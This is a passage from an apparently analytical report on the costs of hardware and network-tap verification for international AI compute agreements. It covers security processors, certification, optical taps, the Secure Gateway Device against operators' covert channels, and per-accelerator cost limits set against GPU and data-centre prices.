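Hardware can take longer. In late November 2026, NIST's *IUT List*, which covers products still at a laboratory, included AMD's Versal, the FPGA family that contains the VP1802. Versal had been on the list for 15 months, and Amazon's Nitro networking module had been on it for 14. Either company may have caused some of its own delay, since a product can join the list as soon as it and its documents reach a laboratory.

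NIST's *Certificate #5247*, which covers the Go software at the lowest level, marks physical security as not applicable and gives no assurance about the strength of the keys the software generates. A security processor would need a much higher level. Petrie and Aarne counted only four devices with the top rating in 2025 and were unsure how well those would withstand attacks by a state.

A certificate also applies to a particular version. NIST charges $2,500 to review the fix for a known vulnerability and $5,500 for a broader update, so four updates a year would cost $10,000–22,000 in fees. But if each update waited 69 days for NIST to begin its review, most of the three months until the next update would already have passed. The parties would have to approve urgent fixes themselves and have them certified later.

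### What rival states would have to check

FIPS certification is only useful to buyers who trust the American and Canadian authorities that run the programme. The Chinese companies Alibaba Cloud and Hikvision evidently trust them enough for commercial purposes, since both have products in NIST's certification queue. But the Chinese government might not let a device certified in the US control its AI chips, and the US might not let a device certified in China control American chips.

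The certificate also doesn't establish that every manufactured chip matches the design. *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Ilhan, Withers and colleagues, 2026) reviews methods for checking this and concludes that none is sufficient alone. Cankaya and colleagues list some of the attacks the review covers. A supplier could hide a flaw in a licensed block, or someone could swap the chip inside its package. A factory could also change the chemical treatment of a few transistors, which alters their behaviour but not their visible layout. Owners can't repair any of these after installation. Ilhan and colleagues recommend that neutral bodies carry out several layers of checks, with the strictest for the most important chips.

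One such layer is to take random chips apart and compare them with the published design. If an attacker has altered a fraction f of the chips, the chance that k samples include at least one altered chip is 1 − (1 − f)^k. Inspectors need 299 samples for a 95% chance of catching an attacker who altered 1% of the chips, almost regardless of how many chips there are. At an assumed $10,000 per scan, that costs about $3 million, or $300 per accelerator in a programme of 10,000 and $3 in a programme of a million. If two states each insist on their own scans, the cost doubles. Catching an attacker who altered 0.1% of the chips would take about ten times as many samples. Scans might also miss the chemical changes altogether.

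The states would also have to agree on what they are checking. Aarne (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability as a Data Center Security Property*, points out that governments can't mandate this kind of technology, or really make agreements about it, without precise standards, which much of it lacks. Negotiating a standard could easily take longer than designing the chip.

The gateway proposed by Cankaya and colleagues avoids part of this expense because it needs no jointly trusted processor and each state could certify its own hardware under its own rules. Cankaya and colleagues still recommend that outside specialists attack the design, since a scheme can fail even when every component works as intended.

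### A first version and its upkeep

The next table combines these estimates for a device that only filters and encrypts. It leaves out the enclosure and the silicon, which differs between the two chip routes.

| One-time item | Basis | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Network card assessment and processor block | Roadmap, 12–44 person-years | $3.6–13.2 million |
| Link logic, drivers and first server | Assumed, 10–30 person-years | $3–9 million |
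| Proof of the critical firmware | seL4, 11–25 person-years | $3.3–7.6 million |
| Chip scans, outside audits and attack tests | Assumed | $5–15 million |
| FIPS 140-3 certificate | ABI Research, up to double for delays | $0.2–0.4 million |
| Total | | $15–45 million |

Checking the device would cost at least as much as designing and programming it. The workload descriptions and automated rule checks would add 38 person-years, or $11.4 million, bringing the total to $27–57 million.

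Upkeep starts when the first units ship. Each yearly figure below is an assumption, and all except the one for site staff again use $300,000 per person-year.

| Recurring item | Assumption | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| Porting | Three new server designs, 3 person-years each | $2.7 million |
| Security patches | 6 person-years for four updates | $1.8 million |
| Outside review of updates | Two parties, 2 person-years each | $1.2 million |
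| Recertification | Fees and laboratory work | $0.1 million |
| Guarded site for keys and assembly | Ten staff at $120,000 | $1.2 million |
| Total | | $7 million |

Five years of upkeep would cost $35 million, possibly more than the first version. Porting is the least predictable cost. A new server that uses the same link may need only new drivers and tests, but a faster link can require a new chip, which adds another $10–25 million in silicon costs even for PCIe.

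Key provisioning gives each device its cryptographic identity. The device generates a private key that never leaves it, and the factory records the matching public key so that other security processors can recognise the device. Anyone who could add a false entry to that record could pass off an unguarded device as a guarded one. Petrie and Aarne suggest that each party monitoring the factory publish its own copy of the record so that outsiders can compare the copies. Staff also have to attach each processor to its accelerator before anyone can divert the accelerator. If provisioning and supervised assembly take half an hour of labour at $60 an hour, they add $30 per device, and this cost doesn't fall as the programme grows.

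Frequent updates also carry a risk for operators. A fleet of 100,000 devices updated four times a year needs 400,000 installations a year. If one in a thousand failed, 400 accelerators a year would stop until someone fixed them.

### AI-assisted design and checking

AI tools could reduce much of this labour, but published evidence about security chips covers what the tools can find more than how many hours they save. *VeriChat* (2026) describes an AI assistant for checking hardware. In one test, a user who knew nothing about a licensed encryption block gradually uncovered a hidden circuit in the block by questioning the assistant. When three particular bytes arrived in order, the circuit leaked the secret key through a status light over eight clock cycles.

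That is a useful result for a non-expert, but the backdoor was easy to find. Random inputs would trigger it about once in 17 million cycles, or every twentieth of a second on an FPGA running at 350 MHz. Someone watching the status light could have found the leak without AI. A state attacker could instead use a 16-byte trigger, which random testing would never hit, and spread the circuit across several blocks. *VeriChat* therefore supports using AI as an extra reviewer, but not as a replacement for the chip scans and outside audits.

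Some evidence suggests that checking has lagged behind design. NIST (2026) says that its reviews have historically struggled to keep up with the number of products and with faster software releases, and it is testing ways to automate them. The drop in first-time silicon success in the Siemens survey also suggests a lag, though changes in who took part may explain some of it. However, NIST's queue became much shorter in 2026.

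If AI cut the cost of designing the block, link logic and drivers by 80% but the cost of checking stayed the same, the first version would cost $10–27 million instead of $15–45 million. Checking would make up about 85% of that, up from about half. Proofs are the most promising place for a further saving, because a small program can verify a finished proof mechanically, whether a person or an AI wrote it. People would still have to decide whether the mathematical description matches what the treaty requires. If AI also cut the cost of the proof by 80%, the total would fall to $7–21 million.

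AI would also make duplicate reviews cheaper. With an open-source design, each state could run its own tools on the same code without having to trust anyone else's. Attackers could also analyze the code with AI, so cheaper analysis may lead to more frequent patches.

### Spreading the cost over a fleet

The table shows each total divided by the number of accelerators covered, assuming one device per accelerator. These figures exclude the $30 for provisioning and any savings from AI.

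| Programme | Total | 10,000 accelerators | 100,000 accelerators | 1 million accelerators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roadmap, lower end | $10 million | $1,000 | $100 | $10 |
| Roadmap, upper end | $100 million | $10,000 | $1,000 | $100 |
| Filter and encrypt, first version | $15–45 million | $1,500–4,500 | $150–450 | $15–45 |
| Filter and encrypt, with five years of upkeep | $50–80 million | $5,000–8,000 | $500–800 | $50–80 |
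| With workload and rule checks, and the same upkeep | $62–92 million | $6,200–9,200 | $620–920 | $62–92 |
| Extra silicon cost of a custom PCIe chip | $10–25 million | $1,000–2,500 | $100–250 | $10–25 |

At 100,000 accelerators, engineering and upkeep for the simpler device cost several times as much per accelerator as the $192 of parts in a custom PCIe unit. They fall to the cost of the parts at around 260,000–420,000 accelerators, or at 10,000–16,000 for an FPGA card with $4,950 of parts. A small programme therefore gains little from a cheaper chip unless it can also reuse engineering from a larger programme, for example by using an existing open design.

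Labour costs affect the choice between an FPGA and an ASIC only where they differ, mainly in the ASIC's extra checking before manufacture. If this checking added $5 million, the crossover volume in the high estimate for the PCIe device, including boards and power, would rise from about 4,300 units to 5,200.

Several programmes that each develop their own device would lose most of the benefit of scale. If five countries each covered 200,000 accelerators with separate designs, each would pay $250–400 per accelerator for engineering and upkeep, compared with $50–80 for a shared design. If each country also spent $5 million on its own audit of the shared design, that would add only $25 per accelerator.

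## Sharing one processor among many accelerators

Guarding the links between a large data centre and the outside world would cost about $4.40 per GPU in hardware, roughly a thousandth of the price of a mid-range FPGA. Devices there can monitor every instruction that enters the building and every result that leaves it, but they can't monitor traffic between accelerators or switch off a particular one. Taps inside the data centre, on the links to storage and between groups of accelerators, would cost about $100–700 per GPU.

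### What each step outward gives up

The table uses the $5,900 given earlier for a mid-range FPGA and two optical transceivers, which together handle 400 Gb/s. A "pod" is a group of servers that the operator installs and wires as a unit. The last row is Cankaya's estimate, and the other rows are $5,900 divided by the number of accelerators.

| What the device guards | Accelerators per device | Hardware per accelerator | What it can't see or block |
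|---|---|---|---|
| One accelerator's network link | 1 | $5,900 | Traffic on the host link and NVLink |
| A server's outside link | 8 | $738 | Anything the eight accelerators send each other |
| A rack's outside link | 72 | $82 | Anything that stays in the rack |
| A pod's outside link | 256 | $23 | Anything that stays in the pod |
| All of a site's outside links | 1,333 | $4.43 | Anything that stays on the site |

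Sharing a device saves money only if the shared link carries less traffic per accelerator. Eight GPUs, each with a 400 Gb/s network card, can send 3,200 Gb/s to the rest of the cluster. Reading all of it would take eight FPGAs, one per GPU, so sharing would save nothing. The lower rows are cheap because they cover only the front-end network, which brings in prompts, programs and data and carries out results.

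These devices therefore give full coverage only if the accelerators behind them have no other way to send data out. In a later working paper, *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, Cankaya considers this practical for groups of a few hundred accelerators that run trained models, because their fastest communication stays inside the group. Training is harder because the guarded area might have to include the whole cluster used for a training run, or the inspector would need extra taps on the fast links between pods.

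Sharing a processor among more accelerators also makes control less precise. A device on a pod's only link can cut off all 256 accelerators together, but it can't cut off just one. A device at the edge of the building can drop messages addressed to a particular machine, but it can't stop that machine from finishing a job it has already received.

### Why the edge is so cheap

A language model does a lot of arithmetic to produce a small amount of text. Cankaya calculates the text output of a pod of 32 servers with 256 Hopper GPUs. The Chinese developer DeepSeek reported that one of its eight-GPU servers generates about 14,800 tokens (words or pieces of words) per second. At that rate, with 26 servers generating text and six processing prompts, the pod produces 385,000 tokens per second.

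Each token can be sent in its own packet of about 250 bytes, so the output is 96 megabytes per second, or 0.77 Gb/s. A token averages about four characters, so nearly all of that is formatting and labels. The same 256 GPUs can send more than 100,000 Gb/s to the rest of the cluster.

xAI's Colossus 1, which Epoch AI estimates cost $9.3 billion, has 200,000 GPUs, or about 780 such pods. Their combined output would be about 600 Gb/s. To allow for other traffic, Cankaya multiplies this by 100, to 60,000 Gb/s, and assigns one FPGA to every 400 Gb/s. The resulting 150 FPGAs and 300 transceivers cost $885,000, or 0.01% of the site. Without the hundredfold allowance, two FPGAs and four transceivers would be enough, at 6 cents per GPU.

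The allowance is a guess, because nobody has published what traffic crosses the edge of an AI data centre. In the working paper, Cankaya lists this as an open question and says the cost estimate depends on it.

Generating images instead of text probably wouldn't invalidate the estimate. In Cankaya's tests, H100s produced about 300 times as much data per GPU-hour when generating images as when generating text. But packaging already makes the text about 60 times larger, so image traffic would be only about five times the traffic from packaged text.

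Training across several sites could make the original estimate too low, because the sites would have to exchange intermediate results. If each GPU used 1% of a 400 Gb/s network card for this, 800,000 Gb/s would cross the site's edge. Guarding that traffic would take 2,000 FPGAs and cost $59 per GPU, which is 13 times the original estimate but about 0.1% of the cost of the site.

Boards add little. At the $950 estimated earlier for the parts around an FPGA, they raise the cost from $4.43 to $5.14 per GPU.

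Reliability matters much more, because the edge devices have to forward traffic as well as copy it. At Cankaya's figure of $100,000 in daily revenue per pod, the whole site would earn about $78 million a day. It would earn the $885,000 cost of the hardware in 16 minutes, so its owner could easily justify a second set for another $4.43 per GPU. Cankaya expects reliability to be manageable, since more complicated network equipment is already reliable. That is plausible for broken parts, but a second set wouldn't help if a faulty update reached both sets at once.

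Labour would probably cost more than the devices. Cankaya counts only parts, not the physical security that stops someone from running a cable around the taps. If a site needed two guards or technicians on duty at all times, it would have to employ about ten. At $120,000 a year each, they would cost $6 million over five years, or $30 per GPU, nearly seven times as much as the hardware.

### The Secure Gateway Device

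An operator could hide something from a simple tap at the edge by putting it in permitted traffic. The Secure Gateway Device, the gateway design mentioned earlier, is meant to prevent this without requiring a chip that both sides trust. Cankaya and colleagues presented it at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026. It sits just inside the data centre, after the operator's own equipment has removed the outer encryption.

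Its first stage, called an "active warden", overwrites the parts of each packet's header that a sender can choose freely, such as port numbers, because an operator could otherwise encode a message in them. The new values come from the coin-flip protocol, in which each side commits to a secret number before either reveals its own, and the device combines the two. The warden also holds packets briefly and releases them on a fixed schedule, so the gaps between them can't carry a message.

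The inspector's processor then hashes the contents, and the operator checks the hashes through an optical splitter, as described earlier. That check wouldn't reveal secrets hidden in their timing, so the hashes also pass through a second timing stage, which the operator controls. Another splitter lets the inspector's processor confirm that this stage hasn't changed them.

This requires more hardware than Cankaya's edge estimate includes. If the warden and the hashing each needed an FPGA and two transceivers for every 400 Gb/s, the cost would double to about $9 per GPU.

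A hash is useful only if the operator can later produce the data behind it, and storing that data could cost far more than the taps. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a year's output from 100,000 GPUs generating text at full speed would fill 1,260 petabytes of hard drives, at a cost of about €22.5 million, or €225 per GPU. That is roughly 50 times the cost of the taps. The estimate is deliberately high because it assumes the operator stores the packaging around every token. Storing only the tokens and rebuilding the packaging when needed could cut the cost by a factor of 50 or more.

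Engineers would probably cost far more than parts in a pilot, as Cankaya and colleagues expect. Four engineers working for six months at $300,000 a year each would cost $600,000, about a hundred times the price of one FPGA and two transceivers. This comparison covers only the gateway, but a demonstration also needs a server to monitor and another to check the results. If the team couldn't borrow or rent GPUs, buying 16 at $30,000 each would add $480,000.

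Much of the engineering is unfinished. The team's simulation of the header rewriting ran at about 39 megabits per second, a ten-thousandth of the speed of a 400 Gb/s link. Researchers at Rice University built a much faster warden from a programmable network switch, but according to Cankaya, nobody has yet built one in FPGA logic.

The design would also let some hidden data through, even with better hardware. Language models don't always give exactly the same output when an inspector reruns them, so an operator could hide data in the small differences. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that about 0.1 bits per token would get through. For 200,000 GPUs each generating 2,000 tokens per second, that is 40 megabits per second, enough to smuggle out a one-terabyte model in under three days.

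If the hidden data were text at 16–32 bits per token, the operator could secretly send out the work of about 600–1,250 of the 200,000 GPUs. This is the worst case, in which every GPU generates text and the operator controls all of it. Software that makes a model's outputs exactly repeatable would reduce how much the operator could hide, and DeepSeek has released some. Until such software is standard, monitoring at the edge will detect large violations better than small ones.

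### Taps on the storage network

Taps on the links between accelerators and storage can show which models and training data an accelerator loads, and when it saves its progress. These links are much busier than the edge. In Cankaya's example, the pod's 128 storage ports could carry 25,600 Gb/s at full speed. DeepSeek's published figures for its file system show that such traffic comes in bursts, peaking at about 40 gigabytes per second and averaging about three. Cankaya therefore assumes that the ports are 6% busy on average and that several pods share a bank of FPGAs, so their bursts even out. Capacity for twice the average, about 3,000 Gb/s per pod, should then be enough.

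Three to six FPGAs per pod would cost $15,000–30,000, and the optical receivers another $20,000–30,000. The total is $35,000–60,000, or $137–234 per GPU. That is 0.3–0.5% of a pod's share of the cost of Colossus 1, which is about $12 million, and it matches the range in the main text of Cankaya's research note.

The note's appendix gives 0.6–0.75% instead, probably because it includes $40,000 for replacement transceivers. A pod needs these if none of its storage links use single-mode fibre, the type best suited to optical taps. With the cheaper receivers and these transceivers, the total is $75,000–90,000, which is 0.6–0.75% of $12 million. But the appendix then presents the $40,000 as an additional cost, so adding it to the higher range would count it twice. The lower range applies to a pod that already has suitable fibre.

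Three FPGAs may be too few, though. Cankaya assigns one FPGA to every 400 Gb/s at the edge, and at that ratio the storage links would need eight, for a total of $60,000–70,000. Three could keep up only if each received about 1,000 Gb/s, which is nearly all that the fastest lanes on a KU15P can receive.

The estimate also relies on the operator not using every storage link at once. Cankaya considers this a minor scheduling rule, and the taps could check whether the operator follows it. Without the rule, a pod would need 64 FPGAs, which would cost $1,250 per GPU.

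### Sampling the links between pods

When many pods train one model, they constantly exchange gradients, the numbers used to adjust the model. Cankaya's pod has 256 links for this, with a combined capacity of 204,800 Gb/s in both directions. Hashing all of this traffic would take 512 FPGAs and cost $10,000 per GPU.

Cankaya's alternative is to put a splitter on every link and feed them all into an optical switch, which connects one randomly chosen link at a time to a single FPGA. The switch would cost an estimated $10,000–15,000, based on a retail price of about $5,000 for a version with a quarter as many ports. Adding a $5,000 FPGA, the splitters and perhaps an amplifier for the weakened light brings the total to about $25,000 per pod. That is $98 per GPU, or 0.2% of the pod's price.

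This setup would capture about 0.01% of the traffic, which could be enough to expose a secret job. The pods exchange large arrays of numbers called tensors, and each tensor is practically unique to the computation that produced it. An inspector can rerun part of the declared job and check whether it produces the captured tensor. If each tensor has an independent one-in-10,000 chance of capture, a secret job that sends 30,000 of them has a 95% chance of having at least one captured. The operator must not be able to predict which link will be sampled next, and every link needs a splitter, or the secret job could use the links that lack one.

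A faster sampler would need little extra hardware, since the FPGA could hash everything on the chosen link, about 20 times as much. Storing the evidence would be harder. Reruns of training often differ slightly from the original, which changes the hash completely, so the inspector may need the tensors themselves. At a sampling rate of 0.01%, a week of tensors would fill about 55 hard drives per pod. At the price Cankaya and colleagues use, the drives would cost €28,000, about as much as the tap, so the inspector would have to check and delete samples quickly.

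The optics could also cost more than Cankaya estimates. The DR4 transceivers in the edge estimate split each link across four fibres in each direction. If the links between pods used the same type, following one direction of a link would take four switches instead of one, which would raise the total to $55,000–70,000 per pod. Cankaya lists this splitting among the unsolved problems.

Splitters can also make the network less reliable. Even one that diverts only a tenth of the light weakens the signal on the main link, and measurements from Meta's data centres show that some links have little signal strength to spare. Cankaya expects such splitters to measurably increase failures across a large fleet. A brief interruption on one link can disrupt an entire training job, so the lost work could cost more than the $98 per GPU.

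Tapping the links inside a pod would reveal more but cost more. Many of these links use multimode fibre, which generally loses too much light for a splitter, so the operator would have to replace the transceivers. Cankaya's component list includes 512 transceivers per pod. If they came as 256 double units at $585 each, the price Cankaya gives for the storage links, they would add $150,000, for a total of $175,000.

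| Tap | Traffic covered | Hardware per pod | Per GPU | Share of site cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edge, with 100 times the text traffic | All | $1,100 | $4.43 | 0.01% |
| Storage, suitable fibre in place | All | $35,000–60,000 | $137–234 | 0.3–0.5% |
| Between pods | About 0.01% | $25,000 | $98 | 0.2% |
| Inside pods, with new transceivers | About 0.01% | $175,000 | $680 | 1.5% |

The first three taps together would cost about $240–340 per GPU, far less than an FPGA on each accelerator's network link. A limited supply of optical switches could delay the third tap. Equipping the equivalent of 15 million H100s would take about 58,600 switches. According to Cankaya, manufacturers made roughly 10,000 in 2023, and one forecast puts production at just over 50,000 in 2029.

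### What only a closer device can do

Optical taps can't reach traffic on copper wires, which connect all 72 GPUs in an NVL72 rack, and the retimer-based alternative requires manufacturers' cooperation. This gap is growing, because Nvidia plans a much larger copper-connected system, the NVL576. Cankaya thinks a single NVL576 could train what counted as a frontier model in April 2026. Taps on the system's links would miss all the traffic inside it, so an inspector would have to rely on the edge and storage taps to spot the instructions, data and results.

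Google's TPUs leave a similar gap, partly because of copper. A pod can hold more than 9,000 TPUs, enough to train a frontier model without using any link between pods. Copper wires connect the TPUs within each of the pod's building blocks, called cubes. The links between cubes are optical, but they send light both ways through the same fibre and have very little optical power to spare for a splitter.

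Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) describe the same trade-off in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*. To capture everything that AI chips send each other, engineers would have to redesign or modify the hardware right next to the chips, some of which is proprietary or shares a package with them. Taps on the links between servers capture less of this traffic but are easier to build, because those links are slower and more standardised. Baker and colleagues suggest that such taps may be useful mainly as a supplement to rerunning parts of the declared work.

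The number of devices depends on how much undeclared computing an agreement can tolerate. Baker and colleagues expect that keeping the margin of error small may require a sensor or tap for every accelerator, which means making and installing millions of them. With a larger margin, one per rack might be enough. Either way, they think nobody yet knows how to establish from captured traffic that a cluster ran only the declared program, so the price of a tap doesn't include everything needed to make its data useful.

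The distance between the security processor and the accelerator matters even more for enforcement. A security processor on each accelerator can block that chip alone, or stop it from exchanging data with unapproved partners. If the processor fails, only its accelerator stops, not a whole pod or site. It can also stay with the accelerator inside a sealed enclosure, whereas an edge device protects a building and can do nothing about accelerators the operator has moved to a secret site. Baker and colleagues list tamper-proof servers that block forbidden work as one way to deal with such sites.

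Limiting bandwidth costs less than inspecting all the data. Training across many accelerators needs far more communication than running a finished model, so a device that caps the speed between groups of accelerators could prevent such training while still allowing finished models to run, without reading any data. *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* reports experiments that support this distinction and mentions a prototype, built by the engineering firm Amodo, that uses DPUs to limit each server tray's bandwidth. At the $3,400–6,200 estimated earlier for a BlueField-4, one DPU per four-GPU tray would cost $850–1,550 per GPU. If the operator would have bought the DPUs anyway, the added cost would be mostly software and checking. However, a cap between trays wouldn't limit what the GPUs in a rack send each other over NVLink.

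## Totals per accelerator, set against the price of the accelerator

In a programme covering 100,000 accelerators, a custom chip on the host link or an adapted network card would add about $1,150–1,180 per accelerator for chip, board, power and engineering. That is just under 2% of the roughly $62,500 per GPU that a complete data centre of Nvidia GB200 systems costs. One FPGA per accelerator would add about $7,800, or 12%. As a share of the GPU's price alone, these percentages would be two-thirds higher.

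### What an accelerator costs

Epoch AI's *NVIDIA’s B200 costs around $6,400 to produce, with memory accounting for half* breaks down the cost of making a standard Blackwell GPU. High-bandwidth memory (HBM), which sits beside the processor in the same package, costs $2,900. Packaging costs $1,100, and packages that fail their final test add about $1,000. The two processor dies cost $900. The estimate leaves out Nvidia's research and software and the server around the GPU.

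A B200 sells for $30,000–40,000, about five times what it costs to make. For GPUs sold in larger systems, Epoch AI estimates $33,000–42,000 each in the GB200 and $38,000–49,000 in the GB300, which has about 100 GB more memory per GPU. These ranges may be slightly too high. Epoch AI's sales model divides Nvidia's revenue by such prices and yields about 2.5 million Blackwell GPUs by October 2025, fewer than the three million given by Nvidia's chief executive.

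Morgan Stanley expects Nvidia to charge large cloud companies $55,000 per Rubin GPU, according to Tom's Hardware. Wccftech's *NVIDIA’s Vera Rubin Rack Hit With 435% Memory Price Surge* gives the investment bank's figure for the previous generation as about $2.5 million for 72 GPUs, or $35,000 each. This is below Epoch AI's range for the GB300, probably because the bank lists memory separately. Adding the GB300's 288 GB of memory at $15 per gigabyte would bring the price to about $39,000.

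The same correction matters more for Rubin because memory prices have risen so much. Bernstein, another investment bank, also uses $55,000 per GPU and adds $1.09 million for a rack's HBM. That is about $15,000 per GPU, so a Rubin GPU with its memory costs about $70,000.

### What the rack and the data centre add

*Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga, 2026) puts the price of a GB200 NVL72 rack at $3.0 million. Land, the building, electrical systems, cooling and other items add $1.5 million, so the rack is 67% of a $4.5 million total. The rack costs $41,700 for each of its 72 GPUs, and the complete data centre costs $62,500 per GPU. The total assumes that the owner buys electricity rather than building a power plant.

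Other estimates suggest that $62,500 is towards the low end. In *The Cost and Network Limits of Space-Based AI Compute*, van Berkel (2026) gives $35–60 billion for a one-gigawatt site with 8,000 racks, which is $61,000–104,000 per GPU if each rack holds 72 GPUs. However, van Berkel attributes only 35–40% of the total to computing hardware, which he puts at $12–20 billion. That is $1.5–2.5 million per rack, less than any of the prices Epoch AI collected for a GB200 rack ($2.6–3.5 million). The 67% share is therefore more credible, even if van Berkel's total is right.

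Bernstein estimates that Blackwell data centres cost about $40.5 billion per gigawatt. If racks draw 120–140 kilowatts each and use 78% of the site's power, the share Bernstein assumes for Rubin, the cost is $87,000–101,000 per GPU, which is also higher than $62,500. Limits calculated from $62,500 are therefore strict.

Estimates for Rubin racks vary more, mainly because of memory. Morgan Stanley expects a rack to cost about $7.8 million, nearly twice as much as a GB300 rack. Longport reports that the figure could fall to $6.7 million if cloud companies buy memory directly, though they would still pay for that memory. Zafar's *Bernstein Warns NVIDIA's Vera Rubin Racks Will Hit $9.1 Million* attributes Bernstein's higher estimate to its forecast that HBM will reach $53 per gigabyte in 2027, up from $16.60 in June 2026.

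*英伟达数据中心成本大涨，这笔账对科技巨头还划算吗?*, a Chinese account of Bernstein's analysis by 卜, puts the cost of a whole one-gigawatt site with about 3,557 Rubin racks at $47.3 billion, or $185,000 per GPU. Pilz and colleagues estimated that the hardware of xAI's Colossus, the largest AI supercomputer as of March 2025, cost $7 billion, or $35,000 for each of its 200,000 GPUs.

### The tolerable increases in dollars

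Petrie and Aarne offered their percentages (1–2% in typical scenarios, 5% under regulation and 20% with high-level buy-in) as a rough guess, so the dollar amounts below are rough too. The GB200 chip price is the midpoint of Epoch AI's range, and the H100 price is Epoch AI's figure for 2025.

| Base | Price per accelerator | 1–2% | 5% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 chip | $26,000 | $260–520 | $1,300 | $5,200 |
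| GB200 chip | $37,500 | $375–750 | $1,875 | $7,500 |
| GB200 rack | $41,700 | $417–833 | $2,080 | $8,330 |
| GB200 data centre | $62,500 | $625–1,250 | $3,125 | $12,500 |
| Rubin chip with memory | $70,000 | $700–1,400 | $3,500 | $14,000 |
| Rubin data centre | $185,000 | $1,850–3,700 | $9,250 | $37,000 |

The data-centre rows match how Petrie and Aarne word their goal. However, NVL72 racks have no PCIe host link between CPU and GPU, so a device for that link would go into an ordinary eight-GPU server. Epoch AI cites an estimate that such a server, with H100s, sells for about 38% more than its GPUs. The same premium on a $35,000 B200 gives $48,300. Adding $20,800 for the building, power and cooling brings the total to about $69,000, close enough to $62,500 to use one base for both.

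Chip price is a poor base for comparing the relative cost of a security processor across chip makers. Google designs its own TPUs and pays a manufacturing partner to supply them, so the price it pays includes much less profit than the price of an Nvidia chip. In Epoch AI's data, the TPU v6e has 5.9 times the performance per dollar of an H100. Its peak performance is slightly lower than an H100's, so it must cost about $4,100. A $1,180 security processor would add 29% to that price but only 3% to the price of a GB200 chip.

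### Five designs

The next table combines the earlier estimates for five designs, each with one processor per job and no redundant copies:

- An FPGA on each accelerator's PCIe 5 host link.
- An FPGA on the 400 Gb/s link that connects an eight-GPU server to the outside.
- A custom ASIC on each accelerator's PCIe 5 host link.
- A security version of the 800 Gb/s network card that each accelerator already needs.
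- A custom ASIC that handles all 18 NVLink connections of a Blackwell GPU.

All amounts are per accelerator, for 100,000 accelerators over five years. "Engineering" includes labour, certification and upkeep, plus the one-time silicon cost of a custom chip. Totals are rounded to the nearest $10.

| Design | Item | Low | Central | High | Origin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FPGA, host link | Chip | $2,500 | $5,000 | $10,000 | Cankaya's cautious price, halved and doubled |
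| | Board | $475 | $950 | $1,900 | Estimate based on CERN's parts list, halved and doubled |
| | Power | $790 | $1,190 | $3,190 | 75 W, based on CERN's card |
| | Engineering | $500 | $650 | $800 | $50–80 million, mostly assumed staffing |
| | Total | $4,270 | $7,790 | $15,890 | |
| FPGA, one per server | Chip | $313 | $625 | $1,250 | As above, shared by eight |
| | Board and optics | $172 | $231 | $350 | As above, plus two $450 transceivers, shared by eight |
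| | Power | $128 | $193 | $515 | 97 W with optics, shared by eight |
| | Engineering | $500 | $650 | $800 | As above |
| | Total | $1,110 | $1,700 | $2,920 | |
| ASIC, host link | Chip | $36 | $72 | $177 | Calculated from die, package and test costs |
| | Board | $60 | $120 | $240 | Assumed parts prices, halved and doubled |
| | Power | $106 | $159 | $425 | 10 W, about the same as a retimer |
| | Engineering | $600 | $825 | $1,050 | As above, plus $10–25 million for silicon |
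| | Total | $800 | $1,180 | $1,890 | |
| Adapted network card | Extra card price | $208 | $416 | $1,456 | Premium of 10% or 20% on $2,080; high case adds a lost bulk discount |
| | Extra power | $21 | $80 | $425 | Assumed 2, 5 and 10 W |
| | Engineering | $500 | $650 | $800 | As for the FPGA |
| | Total | $730 | $1,150 | $2,680 | |
| ASIC, scale-up link | Chip | $244 | $488 | $1,035 | Die-cost calculation; high case from retimer prices |
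| | Board | $100 | $200 | $400 | Assumed |
| | Power | $810 | $1,220 | $3,270 | 77 W, scaled from a retimer |
| | Engineering | $930 | $1,380 | $1,830 | As for the FPGA, plus $43–103 million for silicon |
| | Total | $2,080 | $3,290 | $6,540 | |

The central power figures include five years of electricity and the full construction cost of the capacity used. The low figures assume a lighter load and include only five years' share of the construction cost, while the high figures are for an existing site with no spare power. The inputs are unlikely to all be at their low or high values at once, so the real uncertainty is probably somewhat narrower than these ranges, if the inputs are sound.

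The price of the host-link FPGA is the least certain of the published inputs, because a chip that runs PCIe 5 at full width could cost well over $5,000. The 20% premium for the network card is invented, so the card's $30 advantage over the host-link ASIC is not meaningful.

Chips account for 64% of the cost of putting an FPGA on every host link, but 6% of the cost of the host-link ASIC, where engineering accounts for 70%.

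### Which designs fit the limits

| Design | Share of GB200 data centre (low, central, high) | Strictest limit met | Central share of chip price | Strictest limit met on that base |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FPGA, host link | 6.8%, 12.5%, 25.4% | 20% | 20.8% | None |
| FPGA, one per server | 1.8%, 2.7%, 4.7% | 5% | 4.5% | 5% |
| ASIC, host link | 1.3%, 1.9%, 3.0% | 2% | 3.1% | 5% |
| Adapted network card | 1.2%, 1.8%, 4.3% | 2% | 3.1% | 5% |
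| ASIC, scale-up link | 3.3%, 5.3%, 10.5% | 20% | 8.8% | 20% |

The table shows which limits each design meets under the central estimates. No design meets the 1% limit at this volume, because engineering alone costs $650 per accelerator and the limit is $625. The server FPGA, the host-link ASIC and the network card stay at or below 5% of the data-centre cost even in the high case. An FPGA on every host link exceeds 5% even in the low case.

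The host-link ASIC and the network card meet the 2% limit with less than $105 to spare, but the limit also has to cover the tamper-protected enclosure. An enclosure that cost a few hundred dollars would push both over 2%. Under the 5% limit, the ASIC would leave about $1,950 for the enclosure.

If governments funded the engineering as part of a treaty, AI developers would pay about $350 per accelerator for the host-link ASIC and $500 for the network card, each under 1% of the accelerator's price. The scale-up ASIC would cost them $1,910, or 3.1%, which is within the 5% limit. An FPGA on every host link would still cost them more than 11%.

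Rubin raises the limits faster than it raises the cost of most designs. Each GPU in the NVL72 has two network cards, so adapting both would cost about $1,640 including engineering, or 0.9% of the $185,000. Doubling the hardware cost of the scale-up ASIC, to match Rubin's faster NVLink, brings it to about $5,200, or 2.8%. That is within the 5% limit, but the estimate is speculative because Rubin's NVLink needs Nvidia's own link circuits. Four mid-range FPGAs for the 1,600 Gb/s scale-out link would cost $20,000, or 11%, before boards and power.

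Some of this extra room comes from high memory prices and could disappear if they fall. Bernstein puts the memory and storage in a Rubin rack at $3.2 million, compared with about $2.0 million at historical prices. A return to those prices would lower the data-centre cost to about $168,000 per GPU, which would reduce the 5% limit from $9,250 to $8,400, but none of the Rubin results above would change.

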